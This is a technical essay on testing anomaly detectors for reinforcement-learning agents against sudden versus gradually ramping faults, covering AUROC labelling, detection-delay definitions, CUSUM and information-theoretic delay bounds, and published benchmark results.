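**Equal loss of reward.** The tester runs the agent without a detector and adjusts the strengths of the step and the ramp until both reduce average reward by the same amount. Danesh and Fern didn't aim for equal losses, but some of their published results come close. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, normally earns 3,297. It earned 2,186 with a drifting sensor and 2,195 with a sensor that suddenly dropped to zero. If a detector did much worse on the drift, a difference in lost reward couldn't explain it. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same faults reduced reward by 901 and 749, so the comparison would be less clean.

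Matching by reward is probably the best choice if the alarm is meant to prevent harm, but it also takes the most computation. Danesh and Fern averaged 1,000 runs for each figure, and the match has to be redone for every policy because a fault that barely affects one policy may cause another to fail.

Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues measured how far each fault moved the agent from its normal trajectory, for instance by the typical gap between the states in the faulty run and those in an otherwise identical run without the fault. They then chose five severities per fault, at about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect that the fault could produce. Because they fixed the severities first, they couldn't pick ones that favored their own detector. A step and a ramp at the same percentage can still differ in effect, because the largest effect differs between faults, but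 a tester could use the same measurement to find a step and a ramp with equal gaps.

A compromise that takes little extra work is to keep the final strengths equal and add a second step change at 70% strength. If the detector also does worse on this weaker step than on the full-strength one, some of its poorer performance on the ramp comes from the smaller total perturbation rather than the slow growth.

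### Labels on the early steps of a ramp

To compute an AUROC, the tester has to label each step as normal or perturbed. OOD-RL-Bench labels every step from onset onward as perturbed, as do Danesh and Fern. This is accurate for a step change but not really for a ramp. In the OOD-RL-Bench ramp, the multiplier is 1 at onset, so the first step labeled "perturbed" has no perturbation, and in the next 19 the perturbation is below a tenth of its final strength.

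A detector that scores these steps like normal ones is arguably right, and it still loses AUROC. Suppose a detector can't distinguish the fault from ordinary noise below half strength but separates it perfectly above that. On a step change its AUROC is 1. On the 200-step ramp, 100 of the 334 perturbed steps are below half strength, and on those it can only guess. Its AUROC is then

$$\frac{234}{334}\times 1 + \frac{100}{334}\times 0.5 \approx 0.85.$$

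The loss of 0.15 comes entirely from the labels and the shape of the ramp. A more sensitive detector that needs only a tenth of the final strength would reach 0.97. Noise limits how close any detector can get to 1 because it obscures the early steps. Accumulating evidence over several steps can help, but only once the change has started.

One remedy is to leave out the steps where the perturbation is below some minimum strength. The tester should set that minimum before seeing the detector's scores, for example at the strength where the agent begins to lose reward. Setting it afterwards would amount to removing the steps the detector got wrong.

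Reporting the AUROC separately for different parts of the ramp is more informative. In OOD-RL-Bench, the sudden and gradual versions have the same multiplier for the last 134 steps of the run at the same severity. If the detector separates those steps well in both versions, its lower overall score on the ramp comes from the earlier steps, where the perturbation is weaker. The lander's state can still differ between the two versions during the last 134 steps because the earlier perturbations were different.

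### Where to start counting the delay

The onset of the perturbation is the natural point from which to measure detection delay, because the tester knows it exactly and it is the same for every detector and agent. If the perturbation grows gradually, though, this delay includes time when the perturbation is still too small to warrant an alarm. Testers can instead measure the delay from when the agent's performance first drops.

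That moment is harder to identify because rewards vary from step to step and from flight to flight, so a single run won't show it. The tester can estimate it by holding the perturbation at several constant strengths, finding the weakest one that cuts the average reward by, say, 10%, and noting when the ramp reaches that strength. The estimate is approximate because all the earlier steps of the ramp have also pushed the lander around.

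A detector's results can rank in opposite orders depending on whether its delay is counted from the perturbation's onset or from when the reward begins to fall. Suppose the reward begins to fall at 40% of the perturbation's final strength. A 200-step ramp reaches that strength 80 steps after onset, and a 400-step ramp reaches it after 160. If the detector raises its alarm 110 steps after onset on the faster ramp and 140 steps after onset on the slower one, it does worse on the slower ramp when the delay is counted from onset. It does better on the slower ramp when the delay is counted from the fall in reward, because its alarm comes 20 steps before the fall there and 30 steps after it on the faster ramp.

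The second count is more useful to someone who has to stop a machine before it does damage, but it depends on the policy as well as the detector. A more robust policy's performance drops later, so the same alarm looks earlier. The count also favors detectors that raise false alarms, because a false alarm soon after onset counts as a long warning. It makes sense to report both counts, along with the false alarm rate.

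Cerqueira and colleagues use a different compromise for their data streams. They accept a detection at any time during the drift, or within a fixed allowance after the drift is complete, but they measure the detection time from the start of the drift. They then divide this time by the allowance. They describe the resulting score as running from 0 to 1, but it can go well above 1 for a slow drift. With a 200-step drift and an allowance of 100 steps, a detection at the deadline comes 300 steps after the start and scores 3. Dividing by the drift length plus the allowance would keep the score between 0 and 1.

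### What to report

A test report should state the formula, the ramp length, the final strength and the run length, including how many steps follow the onset. Without these, a reader can't work out how much of the perturbation the detector was exposed to. Published work often omits some of them. Mittag and colleagues list many details that an experiment should document, including the onset, the episode length and the random seeds, but they omit severity and ramp length. Their paper gives the ramp length, but the severity of the ramp in the main results appears only in a configuration file.

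One ramp also isn't enough, because a detector that copes with a 200-step ramp may fail on a slower one. It is better to keep the final strength fixed and vary the length. For a final multiplier of 2.2 and 334 steps after onset, a reasonable set might be:

| Ramp length | Drift rate (multiplier per step) | Accumulated strength, compared with a step change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (step change) | – | 100% |
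| 50 | 0.024 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 85% |
| 200 | 0.006 | 70% |
| 300 | 0.004 | 55% |

The drift rate can't replace the other figures. A multiplier that climbs from 1 to 2.2 in 200 steps and one that climbs from 1 to 1.6 in 100 steps both have a drift rate of 0.006 per step, but the second stops at half the strength.

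## Why a slow ramp is detected later than a step

A ramp that ends at the same strength as a step change is much weaker at first, so even an ideal detector needs longer to detect it. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much longer, and of how much of the delay comes from the detector's settings.

Suppose a detector's score in normal operation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent across time steps. A step change raises the mean to $d$ at onset. A ramp raises it by $b$ per time step, so the mean is $bn$ after $n$ time steps. If $d = 1$ and $b = 0.005$, the ramp takes 200 time steps to reach the same mean as the step change, as in OOD-RL-Bench.

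### The delay of a CUSUM rule

After a step change, CUSUM's running total gains $d-k$ per time step on average, where $k$ is the slack. With an alarm threshold of $h$ for the total, the delay is about

$$\frac{h}{d-k}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, this gives 10 steps. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) justify this kind of estimate with Wald's identity, by which the average total at the alarm equals the average gain per step times the average number of steps. The statistics software maker JMP lists an average of 10.4 steps for the same settings, so the estimate is close for this step change.

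The formula is much less accurate for small step changes. If $d$ equals the slack, the average gain is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay, but JMP's figure is 38 steps. For a step change of 0.25, half the slack, JMP's figure is 139. The delay is finite because noise alone sometimes carries the total over the threshold, and a small shift makes this happen more often. The figure of 465 steps between false alarms at these settings is for a chart that watches for both rises and falls. The rule in this example watches only for rises, so it gives about half as many false alarms.

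On a ramp, the average score stays below the slack for the first $k/b$ steps. During this time the total tends to fall back to zero. Then the average excess itself starts growing by $b$ per step, so after $m$ more steps the total is about $bm^2/2$, and it reaches $h$ when $m = \sqrt{2h/b}$. The whole delay is about

$$\frac{k}{b} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{b}}.$$

With the same settings and $b = 0.005$, the detection delay is 100 + 45 = 145 steps. More than two thirds of that delay passes before the total starts to build up.

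This estimate ignores noise, which matters a lot on slow ramps. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists accurately computed delays for a similar rule with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5.62$. These settings give about one false alarm every 1,730 steps.

| Drift rate, $b$ | Delay by the formula | Computed delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 21.6 |
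| 0.01 | 84 | 61.8 |
| 0.005 | 147 | 98.6 |
| 0.001 | 606 | 275 |
| 0.0005 | 1,150 | 412 |

The formula works for fast ramps, but its prediction is already 50% too high at a drift rate of 0.005, and it is useless once the predicted delay approaches the mean time between false alarms. Another of Knoth's examples has $k = 0.25$, $h = 8$ and a drift rate of 0.0001. The formula predicts a delay of 2,900 steps, but the computed delay is 475. With these settings, a false alarm occurs about every 740 steps even without a perturbation, so the delay could hardly have reached 2,900. By step 475 the ramp has raised the average score by less than 0.05, so many of the alarms counted in the computed delay would probably have occurred without it.

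The computed delays are still much longer for ramps than for steps. The rule with $h = 5.62$ takes about 11.6 steps to detect a step change of 1 and 98.6 to detect the ramp that reaches 1 after 200 steps. At a tenth of that drift rate, the mean delay is 412 steps, which is longer than the 334 steps that follow onset in OOD-RL-Bench. Many runs of that length would end without an alarm, and the tester would record the fault as missed.

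### Evidence per step

To find out whether a better detector could close the gap, statisticians measure how much evidence each score provides for a perturbation. This evidence is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the score is with the perturbation than without it. For a step change of 1, a score of 1.2 provides evidence of $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$, so it is about twice as likely ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$) with the perturbation as without it. A score of 0.3 provides evidence of $-0.2$, which counts slightly against a perturbation.

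The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average evidence per step when the perturbation is present. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define it as

$$D(f_1\,\|\,f_0) = \int f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx,$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of the score without and with the perturbation. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, a shift of $\mu$ in the average gives a divergence of $\mu^2/2$. Because of the square, small shifts provide very little evidence. A shift of 1 provides 0.5 per step and a shift of 0.1 only 0.005. Xie and colleagues plot a step change of 0.1, and it can't be seen by eye even with hundreds of readings on either side. The ramp in this example takes 20 steps to get that far.

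The same quantity explains why CUSUM makes poor use of the start of a ramp. For a step change of size $d$, the evidence in a score $x$ is $d(x - d/2)$. A CUSUM rule with slack $d/2$ adds up exactly this evidence, apart from a constant factor, which is why the usual advice is to set the slack to half the expected shift. With a slack of 0.5, the rule tests for a step change of 1. A score of 0.3 fits "no change" better than it fits a step change of 1, so the rule subtracts 0.2 from its sum, even though the ramp has raised the average score to 0.3 after 60 steps.

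### The limit for any detector

Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999), in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, proved a lower bound on the delay for changes that grow over time, including a linear trend. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended this kind of bound beyond normally distributed data, to changes whose evidence accumulates at almost any rate. Let $g(n)$ be the average total evidence $n$ steps after onset, and let $\alpha$ be the false alarm rate per step. As false alarms become rarer, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about the $n$ for which

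$$g(n) = |\log\alpha|.$$

Roughly speaking, a detector that is allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 steps has to wait until the data are 1,000 times more likely with the perturbation than without it. If evidence is measured as the natural logarithm of that ratio, the detector needs about 6.9 units.

A step change provides the same amount at every step, so its total is $nd^2/2$. A ramp provides $b^2i^2/2$ at step $i$, and the sum over $n$ steps is about $b^2n^3/6$. Neither paper works through this example, but putting its numbers into the formulas gives

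$$n_{\text{step}} = \frac{2 \times 6.9}{1^2} \approx 14, \qquad n_{\text{ramp}} = \left(\frac{6 \times 6.9}{0.005^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 118.$$

| Steps since onset | Evidence from the step change | Evidence from the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 118 | 59 | 6.8 |

The ramp has provided almost no evidence by the time a step change has provided enough for an alarm. Halfway through the ramp's detection delay, only an eighth of the evidence needed for an alarm has accumulated.

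The limits aren't exact at this false alarm rate, so they give only a rough idea of how much of the gap is unavoidable. By the simple formulas, it would be about three quarters, because CUSUM's delays for the ramp and the step change differ by 135 steps (145 against 10) and the limits differ by 104 (118 against 14). But CUSUM detects the step change in 10.4 steps, fewer than the limit of 14. For step changes, Liang and colleagues give a more precise expression that subtracts a constant from $|\log\alpha|$. The constant is negligible when false alarms are extremely rare, but it matters here because $|\log\alpha|$ is only 6.9. The discrepancy is larger on the ramp, where the limit at one false alarm per 1,730 steps is 121 and Knoth's computed delay is 98.6.

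A cruder calculation gives a lower bound on the mean detection delay. Suppose a detector is given the exact onset and drift rate and only has to decide whether the ramp is present. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Xie and colleagues review, identifies the best test for this. If false alarms come at a steady rate of one per 1,730 steps, about 3% of normal runs have one within 50 steps. At that rate, even the best test catches the ramp within 50 steps in only 19% of runs, and within 100 steps in 91%. The mean delay is the sum, over all steps, of the share of runs still without an alarm. Using the best test at every step, this comes to about 70 steps, a figure calculated for this example and not taken from the literature. Real detectors must have a longer delay because they also have to find the onset.

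CUSUM's delay is 11.6 steps on the step change and 98.6 on the ramp. At least 58 of the 87 steps between them would remain however good the detector was on the ramp, so tuning could remove 29 at most. Knoth also lists a rule with a slack of 0.25 and the same false alarm rate that detects the ramp in 86.6 steps, so changing the settings removes 12 of the 29. It is unclear whether any practical detector could remove the other 17. Either way, most of the gap in this example is a property of the ramp, and a tester who sees a detector take several times longer on a ramp shouldn't assume that it was set up badly.

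In theory, not knowing the drift rate adds little to the detection delay. Liang and colleagues prove that, as false alarms become rarer, a version of CUSUM that tries many possible onsets and growth rates reaches the same limit on delay as one given the true rate. In their simulations of exponentially growing changes, the two had similar delays. The first version looks back only over a fixed window, which the proof requires to be longer than the delay.

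### What the cube changes

Evidence from a ramp grows with the cube of time, so some methods that speed up the detection of a step change help much less with a ramp.

Lowering the false alarm rate from one per 1,000 steps to one per million doubles the evidence needed. The limit for the step change also doubles, from 14 to 28 steps, but the limit for the ramp rises only from 118 to 149. A tester can therefore make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small relative increase in delay on ramps. Allowing more false alarms would likewise speed up ramp detection only a little.

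Faster sampling also helps less with a ramp than with a step. Hüselitz, Li and Munk (2025), in *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression*, studied a signal measured $n$ times over a fixed period. The best achievable error in timing the change shrinks like $\log(n)/n$ for a jump but only like $(\log(n)/n)^{1/3}$ for a change of slope. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 readings would therefore divide the error by about 7.5 for a jump and by about 2 for a change of slope, ignoring constants. This assumes that the noise in each reading is independent, which is often untrue of readings taken very close together.

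More sensors help too, though again less on ramps. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derived a delay for several sensors that start drifting together. It falls with the cube root of the combined squared signal, and it closely matched the delays in their simulations. If eight sensors drift equally instead of one, the delay halves, whereas for a step change it would fall to an eighth. (In practice the gain is smaller, because a detector that monitors more sensors needs a higher threshold.)

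Equal evidence is another way to match a step and a ramp, besides equal accumulated strength. If the score rises in proportion to the perturbation, 100 steps at half strength provide only half as much evidence as 50 at full strength. For a ramp of $L$ steps in a run with $N$ steps after onset, the ramp's total evidence as a share of the step change's is

$$1 - \frac{2L}{3N},$$

or 60% for a 200-step ramp with 334 steps after onset. A step change at 77% of full strength would provide the same total. Even then the ramp's evidence comes later, so the delays would still differ.

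Many scores don't rise in proportion to the perturbation. The squared Mahalanobis distance and the squared prediction error grow roughly with its square, as long as the perturbation is large compared with ordinary variation. This can widen the gap between the detection delays for a step change and a ramp, even when the fault is the same. Suppose the ramp's average score follows $(n/200)^2$ instead of $n/200$, so that it still reaches 1 after 200 steps but is only 0.25 when the perturbation is at half strength. Evidence then grows with the fifth power of time, the limit moves from 118 to about 162 steps, and CUSUM's estimated delay rises from 145 to about 178. The delay for a step change stays the same because its score is 1 from the start.

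All these figures assume independent noise. Liang and colleagues discuss an extension to dependent data, where the evidence in each score depends on the scores before it. If half of each step's noise carries over to the next, with the same overall spread, the limit rises from 14 to about 38 steps for the step change and from 118 to about 170 steps for the ramp. The ratio between the two limits shrinks, but the difference in steps grows. A tester who applies the formulas for independent scores to dependent data will tend to underestimate the delays.

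If an agent's policy compensates for a fault so well that the score drifts back to normal, the total evidence may grow too slowly for a reliable alarm. In Liang and colleagues' theory, it has to grow faster than the logarithm of time. A shift that fades slowly enough still meets this condition, but not if its evidence per step falls in proportion to $1/n$.

### When the reference data drift too

The detector described so far compares each score with a fixed reference. Some detectors instead keep updating their reference data so that harmless changes in conditions don't trigger repeated alarms. During a slow ramp, these updates also shift the reference toward the faulty data, which makes the fault harder to detect.

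A detector might average the last 50 scores and subtract the average of the 50 before them. The middles of the two windows are 50 steps apart, so on a ramp with $b = 0.005$ the averages can differ by at most $50 \times 0.005 = 0.25$, apart from noise, no matter how long the ramp continues. The table compares this detector with one that has the same recent window but a fixed reference of 0, on a ramp that levels off at 1 after 200 steps.

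| Steps since onset | Step change, updated reference | Ramp, updated reference | Ramp, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Noise alone gives the difference between two 50-step averages a standard deviation of 0.2. If the threshold is three standard deviations, or 0.6, the step change crosses it after about 30 steps. The average difference produced by the ramp never reaches 0.6, and even at its peak, any one comparison has only about a 4% chance of crossing the threshold because of noise. With the fixed reference, only one of the two averages varies, so three standard deviations is 0.42, which the ramp crosses after about 109 steps.

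A detector that compares two sliding windows can do well on step changes and never respond to a ramp of the same final strength. It also has limited time to detect a step change, because 100 time steps after the change both windows lie entirely in the perturbed period and the detector treats the perturbed state as normal.

A reference that moves gradually has the same weakness. Suppose the detector moves its reference a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the new score after each step. On a ramp, the reference falls behind until it moves as fast as the score, and the gap then stays at $b/\lambda$, which is again 0.25 for $\lambda = 0.02$. If a CUSUM rule with a slack of 0.5 monitors this gap, its total does not tend to grow at any point in the ramp. A smaller slack would let the total grow, but slowly. A constant shift of 0.25 adds 0.03 units of evidence per step, so reaching 6.9 units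 would take about 220 steps, by which time the ramp has levelled off and the gap is closing.

Updating the reference ten times more slowly, with $\lambda = 0.002$, would let the gap eventually grow to 2.5. After 118 steps it would be about 0.53, close to the 0.59 with a fixed reference. So updating the reference doesn't prevent detection, provided the reference changes much more slowly than the fault.

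*The Cost of Learning under Multiple Change Points* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a learner faces a series of separate changes. If the learner misses the first change and keeps its old data, its reference becomes a mixture of old and new conditions. The next change is then harder to distinguish from the reference, so each miss can make another more likely. A ramp is a little like a long series of tiny changes, each too small to detect before it enters the reference.

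Hüselitz and colleagues avoid this by fitting the normal signal once, to the first part of the data, and comparing all later readings with that fit. To detect a change of slope, they give the most recent differences the greatest weight, because those are the largest on a ramp. However, a fixed fit can't adapt when normal behaviour changes.

### Sensor drift and one-step prediction error

A detector that scores prediction errors can miss a drifting sensor even if its reference data never change. Let $s_t$ be the true state at step $t$ and $o_t$ the offset that a faulty sensor adds. The detector receives

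$$x_t = s_t + o_t.$$

Its model predicts the next observation as the current one plus a movement, $g(x_t, a_t)$, which depends on the observation and the action, $a_t$. Assume that the model is accurate on clean data, so $s_{t+1} = s_t + g(s_t, a_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$ with a small random error $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. Subtracting the prediction from the next observation then gives

$$e_{t+1} = \varepsilon_{t+1} + (o_{t+1} - o_t) - \big[\,g(s_t + o_t,\, a_t) - g(s_t,\, a_t)\,\big].$$

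There are two terms apart from the random error. The first is the change in the offset since the last step, regardless of the offset's size. The second is how much the offset alters the model's predicted movement.

When the second term is small, a step change and a ramp produce very different errors. If the offset jumps from 0 to 1, the error is 1 for a single step and then returns to normal, although the sensor is still wrong by 1. If the offset climbs to 1 over 200 steps, the error is only 0.005 at each step. Squaring the error, as PEDM's score does, increases the ratio between these errors from 200 to 40,000.

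The detector could add up the errors without squaring them, since 200 errors of 0.005 also sum to 1. But random errors add up too. If they are independent, their sum after 200 steps has a standard deviation about 14 times that of a single error, so this approach works only with a very accurate model. Predicting further ahead increases the error caused by the ramp, because the offset changes by 0.1 over 20 steps, but predictions also get less accurate with distance.

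Cao and colleagues describe the same effect without a model. Taking the difference between successive readings turns a drift into a constant shift, which standard CUSUM is designed to detect. But the shift is only as large as the drift rate, and differencing doubles the variance of the noise. With $b = 0.005$, the shift is 0.0035 standard deviations. In their data from a simulated aircraft engine, a clear upward trend in one sensor was almost invisible after differencing, and CUSUM on the differences rose only slowly.

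The second term, how much the offset alters the predicted movement, depends on which sensor is faulty. In open air, the moon lander's movement hardly depends on its horizontal position, so an offset in that reading leaves the predicted movement almost unchanged. A lasting offset therefore produces one spike in the prediction error if it arrives suddenly and almost no error if it arrives slowly. An offset in the velocity reading keeps producing errors, because the model uses velocity to predict the next position. If a time step lasts 0.02 seconds and the velocity reading is 1 metre per second too high, the predicted position is wrong by 2 centimetres at every time step until the fault ends. On a ramp, this error grows with the offset and ends up as large as after a step change.

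Sometimes the second term appears only under particular conditions. If the tilt sensor is wrong, the model predicts the wrong direction for the main engine's thrust, so there is little error unless the engine fires. An offset in height may go undetected until the lander nears the ground, when the model predicts the landing too early or too late. The delay then depends mostly on when the lander gets there.

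Whether a detector picks up these errors depends on the size of $\varepsilon$. An error of 0.005 might stand out clearly in a simulator with no randomness and a very good model, but probably wouldn't on hardware with noisy sensors. If the policy also reads the faulty sensor, the error may rise further because the agent steers into unfamiliar states, possibly long after the sensor began to drift.

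The derivation applies to sensor offsets but not to changes in physics. In the OOD-RL-Bench ramp, a multiplier $m$ scales every movement of the lander, so the one-step prediction error is about $(m-1)$ times the normal movement. This error depends on how far the multiplier has risen rather than how fast it is rising, so a one-step detector should eventually catch the ramp, with a delay like those calculated for ramps in the score. A detector's delay on a physics ramp is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a sensor that drifts at a similar pace.

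## What happened when detectors faced steps and ramps

Few researchers have tested the same detectors on a sudden and a slow version of one fault. Mittag and colleagues come closest with OOD-RL-Bench, in which the moon lander's movements become too large either at once or over 200 steps. Danesh and Fern compared a slowly drifting sensor with sensors that failed suddenly. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested sensor drift at 16 rates, from almost nothing to very fast, but no step changes.

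### The same fault as a step and as a ramp

In OOD-RL-Bench, one trained policy flew 20 flights with the step change and 20 with the ramp, and eight detectors scored every flight. The table covers two of them. PEDM, which scores prediction errors, had the highest AUROC on both faults. The window detector, which compares summary statistics of the last few observations with normal ones, had the shortest average delay on both.

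| | Step change | 200-step ramp |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM: AUROC | 0.927 | 0.869 |
| PEDM: false positive rate at 95% detection | 0.170 | 0.487 |
| PEDM: average delay, out of 334 steps | 297.3 | 326.1 |
| Window detector: AUROC | 0.899 | 0.799 |
| Window detector: average delay | 26.9 | 81.3 |

Every figure was worse on the ramp than on the step, but the differences varied widely in size. PEDM's AUROC fell by only 0.058, while its false positive rate nearly tripled.

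Some of the loss comes from the ramp's smaller accumulated strength, which is about 70% of the step change's. Mittag and colleagues also ran PEDM on step changes of five severities, and those results roughly indicate how much the smaller total matters.

| Severity of the step change | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.2 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.4 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
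| 0.6 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.8 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The step change in the main results has the same figures as the last row, so its severity was presumably 0.8. If the ramp also ended at 0.8, a step change with the same accumulated strength would have a severity of about 0.56. Interpolating between the rows for 0.4 and 0.6 gives an AUROC of about 0.87 for that step change, the same as PEDM's AUROC on the ramp. By this estimate, the ramp's smaller accumulated strength explains PEDM's lower AUROC, and the slow growth did not reduce it further. The slow growth did raise the false positive rate, which was 0.487 on the ramp, compared with about 0.31 from the same interpolation.

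The false positive rate suffers more because of where its threshold has to be. To catch 95% of the 334 perturbed steps in a flight, the detector can miss only about 17 of them. But at severity 0.8, the ramp's multiplier stays below 1.2 for the first 33 steps. Suppose a detector separates faulty steps from normal ones perfectly, except during the first $m$ steps of the ramp, when its scores look just like normal ones. To reach 95%, it has to flag some of those $m$ steps too, and it then flags the same share of normal steps:

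$$1 - \frac{0.05 \times 334}{m}$$

With $m = 33$, the false positive rate is 0.49, although the AUROC is still 0.95. The rate is 0.17 with $m = 20$ and 0.83 with $m = 100$. PEDM also makes mistakes on later steps, so its real scores must differ from these. But a few dozen nearly normal steps at the start of a ramp are enough to raise the rate this much. A tester who excluded those steps would probably get a much lower rate from the same detector.

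### How late the alarms came

The window detector took three times as long to raise an alarm on the ramp as on the sudden change, 81 steps instead of 27. At severity 0.8, the multiplier after 81 steps is about 1.5, or 41% of the way to its final value, so the alarm comes late but still well before the fault is complete.

The window detector may have become slower on every flight, or it may have failed completely on a few. Each flight without an alarm counts as 334 steps, so three or four more of them would raise the average from 27 to 81 even if the detector were as fast as before on the others. Mittag and colleagues report the averages but not the number of flights without an alarm.

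Some of the window detector's alarms on the ramp may also have been false. In another test, where the sensor readings arrived several steps late, its AUROC was 0.533, barely better than guessing, but it still raised an alarm after 73 steps on average. In a third test, where the physics changed only while the policy was firing the main engine, the detector's AUROC was 0.489 and its average delay was about 225 steps. Many of the ramp alarms could have been false if the delay on a clean flight is nearer to 73 steps, but most were probably real if it is nearer to 225. Measuring the time to the first alarm on the clean twins would show which is the case.

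PEDM's delays are of little use for comparing steps with ramps, because both are close to the maximum. Its average of 326 on the ramp could come from a single alarm at step 176 after onset and none on the other nineteen flights. Its high alarm threshold made it late on both faults, and it probably raised an alarm on very few flights. With a lower threshold in the follow-up study, PEDM's delays were short, but Mittag and colleagues report none for the ramp, so there is no published figure for how long a sensibly tuned PEDM takes to detect it.

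It is also unclear how many of the window detector's 54 extra steps a better detector could have avoided. Calculating the maximum would require knowing how the window detector's scores rise with the multiplier and how much they vary in normal flight.

### More policies and two more environments

OOD-RL-Bench's main weakness is that all these results come from one policy in one environment. The follow-up study used ten policies for each environment and tested both faults on the lander, Acrobot and Breakout. The table gives the AUROC for the step change, then for the ramp, each averaged over five severities.

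| Detector | Lander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.790 → 0.729 | 0.948 → 0.894 | 0.727 → 0.667 |
| Window detector | 0.723 → 0.657 | 0.621 → 0.584 | 0.917 → 0.847 |
| CUSUM | 0.490 → 0.501 | 0.414 → 0.428 | 0.629 → 0.610 |

PEDM lost between 0.054 and 0.061 in each environment, almost exactly what it lost in the original test. The 95% confidence intervals for the step and the ramp don't overlap in any of the three environments, so the loss isn't specific to one policy. On the lander, fourteen of the fifteen detectors did better than guessing on the step change, and all fourteen did worse on the ramp. Some of the loss could come from the severities, which Mittag and colleagues chose separately for each fault.

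The ranking of the detectors hardly changed between the step and the ramp. On Breakout, the window detector came first on both faults and PEDM was near the bottom on both. On the lander, PEDM moved from third place to first, but the top three were within 0.015 AUROC of each other on both faults. A tester who only wants to know which detector best separates faulty from normal timesteps in a given environment could therefore probably use a step change alone. The ranking doesn't carry over to other environments. PEDM had the highest AUROC of all fifteen detectors on the lander's ramp and the third lowest on Breakout's.

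One detector that averages its score over the last 20 time steps fell from 0.805 to 0.724 on the lander, a larger loss than PEDM's. Averaging gave this detector a high AUROC on many faults but didn't prevent the loss on the ramp, even though reducing noise might be expected to help with a slow fault.

### Why CUSUM did not lead on the ramp

PEDM did best on the ramp, although Mittag and colleagues had expected the ramp to suit CUSUM. CUSUM's average AUROC over all nine faults was 0.495. In the follow-up study, CUSUM performed close to chance on the lander for both the step and the ramp.

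The likely reason is that CUSUM, in the follow-up study, accumulated the distance of each state variable from its average over normal flights. A lander starts high and ends on the ground, so its height is above average for a long stretch of every normal flight and below average for another. The total grows during both stretches even without a fault, and a slightly exaggerated movement changes it very little. Mittag and colleagues attribute the results that surprised them to calibration and time trends.

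The theory that makes CUSUM attractive assumes an input whose average stays constant until something changes. Height doesn't meet this condition, though the prediction errors of a good model might come close. The result is therefore a reason to choose the input carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether accumulation helps detect ramps. A tester could check that by running CUSUM on PEDM's scores for the same flights.

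### Looking further ahead

Danesh and Fern's 2021 tests offer a less controlled comparison, but they covered seven environments and varied how far ahead the detector predicted, which matters for slow faults. Their main detector used five neural networks with memory to predict future observations from all the earlier ones. Each network made eight predictions, and the anomaly score was the average distance between the predictions and the actual observation. To predict 10 or 20 steps ahead, the networks treated their own predictions as observations.

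Danesh and Fern tested four sensor faults: constant noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and drift, the only one that grew over time. With a prediction horizon of one step, AUROC was clearly lower for drift than for the other three. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved it a great deal. For the other faults, a horizon of one step was best in the vast majority of environments, and longer horizons made the results for the stuck sensor much worse.

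The improvement on drift fits the reasoning about sensor offsets, because a drifting reading changes very little in one step and more over twenty. Danesh and Fern suggest that longer horizons make the stuck sensor harder to detect by spreading the score over time. Lower prediction accuracy at longer horizons is probably another reason. When a sensor is stuck at zero, its reading soon conflicts with the other sensors' readings, which show that the agent is moving. One-step predictions may therefore already be wrong at every step, in which case predicting further ahead mostly adds error.

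When Danesh and Fern increased the horizon from 1 to 10 steps, the AUROC averaged over all eight kinds of fault fell in all seven environments, by between 0.009 (the cart and pole) and 0.059 (Hopper). The alarms also came later, typically by about the length of the horizon, and false alarms did not decrease. Because most of the faults in this benchmark are sudden, a tester who picked the horizon with the best average would choose one step, which was the worst of the three horizons for detecting gradual drift.

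Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, however. In one table, the detector's average AUROC over the four sensor faults on the lander is 1.00 at a horizon of one step. That is possible only if drift also scored 1.00, in which case it was no harder to detect than the others. Another table has an average of 0.86 over all eight faults. Given the 0.82 for changes in physics, this implies about 0.90 for the sensor faults, which is compatible with a poor result on drift. It is plausible that drift was harder to detect, but how much harder is uncertain.

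The delays are even less informative. Danesh and Fern pool drift with the other three sensor faults, and the average delay for the lander is about five steps. Even if the other faults had no delay, drift's average couldn't exceed about 20 steps, unless runs without an alarm were left out. A slow drift has barely begun after 20 steps. The detector raised false alarms on about 7% of normal steps for the lander, so many of the alarms on drift may also have been false. Alternatively, the drift may have started with a jump, which the description of the noise allows.

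Sudden faults weren't always easy to detect either, and the type of fault can matter as much as how quickly it develops. Averaged over the four kinds of prediction model that Danesh and Fern tried, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for sudden changes in physics, such as wind or stronger gravity.

### Detection against drift rate

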